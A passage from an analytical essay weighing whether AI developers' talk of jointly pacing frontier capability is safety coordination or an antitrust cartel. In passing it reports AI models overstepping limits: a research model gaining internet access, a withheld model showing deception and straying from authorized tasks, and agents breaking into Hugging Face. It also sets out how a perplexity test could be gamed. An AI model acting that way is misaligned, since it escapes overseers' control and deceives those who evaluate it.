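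Defenders of private coordination can reply that the president opposed regulation and that Congress may take longer to act than the 6 to 12 months in which Amodei expects much more dangerous swarms. This is a good argument for letting developers share warnings and testing methods immediately, but a weaker one for an open-ended limit on progress, because an emergency justifies a short agreement better than a long one.

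A government body can also lack independence. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff were reporting informally to a White House office in November. If such a center decided which models were safe enough to release, a president could favor some developers over others. The independent audits that critics demand should therefore be independent of politicians as well as companies.

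### The second essay and the perplexity proposal

By November Amodei was asking mainly for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had started following parts of the proposal voluntarily. Neither legislation nor one company's voluntary action carries much antitrust risk.

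In the second essay, Amodei also rejects a pause in development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. For those who fear Chinese AI, the controls make a domestic slowdown less dangerous because they reduce the chance that China catches up in the meantime. They would also make a slowdown more profitable, because they weaken some of the foreign companies that customers might otherwise turn to. Support for the controls therefore fits both a safety plan and a plan to protect market share, so it is weak evidence of motive.

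On November 30 OpenAI again proposed an agreement among developers, this time with a measure, perplexity, which Pachocki suggested. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

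Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word (strictly, each word or fragment of a word), assigns a probability to every possible next one. If it gave the words that actually followed the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

For example, a model that gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 256^(1/4), which is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

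The measure has advantages for an agreement that has to be both effective and fair. It gives a single number, which an auditor could compute on a secret set of texts. It also sets an absolute level, so a follower could catch up with the leader. A developer may pass the limit once it has shown adequate safeguards, so the terms would not simply cap quality.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, can make the model much better at working alone without making it any better at predicting text, so two models with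 the same perplexity can differ greatly in ability.

A developer might game the measure by making its model spread its probabilities more evenly. Suppose the model gives the right next word a probability of 1/2 every time, and the developer lowers this to 1/4, with each alternative below 1/4. The perplexity doubles from 2 to 4, so the model looks half as good. But it still ranks the right word first every time, and the developer can reverse the change after the test.

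Kaplan's point about reinforcement learning also raises a safety problem, because a perplexity limit could lead developers to rely more on that method. The attorneys general blamed it for the behavior of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, since it rewards models for reaching a goal and so can teach them to take reckless measures. A limit that combined perplexity with tests of what agents can do would be harder to game, but it would lose the simplicity of a single number.

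A developer's view of the yardstick may also reflect its commercial position. A perplexity limit burdens a company that is strong in prediction more than one that is strong in reinforcement learning. If OpenAI expected to gain more from reinforcement learning than its rivals, it would have a selfish reason to propose the limit, and a company in the opposite position would have one to object. Outsiders could check this if every leading developer published comparable figures, so Kaplan's decision to publish Anthropic's is a useful start.

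The exchange could help either side in the lawsuit. Two of the alleged conspirators were still arguing in December over how to measure capability, so they had probably not agreed in September on how much to allow. But they were now discussing a number in public. If OpenAI announced that it would stay above a certain perplexity as long as others did, and Anthropic then announced the same figure, a plaintiff could compare them to the airlines that posted fares and waited for their rivals to match them.

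### What the companies gave up by themselves

OpenAI most clearly slowed its own work. On August 18, almost four weeks before Amodei's essay, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It paused again from September 20 to October 1, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

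The evidence suggests that OpenAI decided on the second pause alone, although a plaintiff could present it as OpenAI keeping its side of the bargain because it began two days after the *Buist* filing. OpenAI had its own specific incident to explain the pause, and it resumed after eleven days, once it had changed its containment. Eleven days is about 3 percent of a year's training time, a real loss for a company whose competitors keep working.

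Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. This decision also looks unilateral, and it is better evidence of caution than a charter or a donation, because OpenAI lost sales that its rivals could pick up. But OpenAI may have given up less than it seems. The tests reportedly found more deception and more trouble staying within authorized tasks, and business customers might not have wanted such a model.

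OpenAI's containment measures are also relevant to whether developers need a joint limit. Amodei's most concrete fear was that agents would escape and attack other computers, and a developer can reduce that danger by cutting off internet access during training, without agreeing on pace with other developers. An advocate of pacing can answer that containment might fail against more capable models, that customers will want agents with internet access after release, and that one developer's precautions don't protect against a careless rival. Each answer supports common minimum rules on containment more directly than it supports a limit on how fast everyone's models improve. Amodei's other fear, that AI will improve itself faster than people can understand it, is a much better argument for limiting speed.

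Developers kept releasing strong models. Meta, which is not a defendant in *Buist*, introduced Muse Wonder on October 12, the month OpenAI had planned to release the model it shelved. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in mid-November. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, then ranked Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If the four defendants had agreed to withhold better models, they were breaking that agreement.

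Releases are an imperfect guide to the pace of development, because companies may have trained these models before September. METR had more direct evidence from inside Anthropic. In October it put the company's rate of improvement at about twice its earlier level, so the developer that had called for pacing was still accelerating. This counts against the plaintiffs' claim that a pact had already harmed customers. It also means that the public had received little of the safety benefit Amodei promised, apart from better checks and OpenAI's own precautions.

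### The tests applied

No joint limit had become public by December 5, so some of the tests apply only to proposals and to what the companies did separately:

| Test | What is known | What is undisclosed or unsettled | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the limit name a danger and a threshold? | Amodei names self-improving AI and swarms of agents; OpenAI suggests perplexity | The threshold, and how it relates to either danger | Passes on the danger, not yet on the limit |
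| Does it leave prices and customers alone? | The plaintiffs allege slower improvement, not price-fixing | What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed | Unknown |
| Can others join? | Amodei would include frontier developers in democratic countries | Entry criteria, who applies them, and the position of start-ups | Doubtful, since it excludes some by identity |
| Do the strongest members bear the burden? | Amodei expects no loss of commercial advantage; OpenAI proposes absolute levels | The form of the final limit | Poor for a limit on rates, better for a ceiling |
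| Can members be safer than required? | OpenAI paused and withheld a model alone; Amodei wants competition on safety | Whether any private understanding discourages it | Passes |
| Do members disclose enough? | The essays, replies and proposals are public | Agendas and minutes of the talks | Partly passes |
| Does an outsider check? | Anthropic has embedded evaluators | Who would check a joint limit, and who would look for collusion on prices | Passes for Anthropic's safety work only |
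| Does it end? | OpenAI's limits would give way to adequate safeguards | Who judges the safeguards, and any final date | Unsettled |
| Does the market show a restriction? | Strong models kept appearing, and Anthropic's improvement sped up | The pace inside the other developers | No sign of an effective slowdown |
| Have members accepted costs a cartel would avoid? | OpenAI lost training time and delayed a product | The size of the loss, and whether anyone would accept an outside veto | Favors OpenAI's sincerity, says little about a pact |

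The favorable results mostly concern what companies did on their own. The less favorable results concern joint action, where outsiders know least.

The largest gap in the public evidence concerns the talks among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The three companies could narrow it by publishing the dates, participants and subjects of their meetings, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker. They could also let an independent antitrust lawyer read the full record and report whether they discussed release dates, computing power or prices. If the talks were about testing and accidents, disclosure would do the companies little harm and would rebut the most damaging reading of Lehane's statement. Their lawyers might still object while *Buist* is pending, because anything the companies published could become evidence. A refusal now would therefore be only weak evidence that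 they have something to hide.
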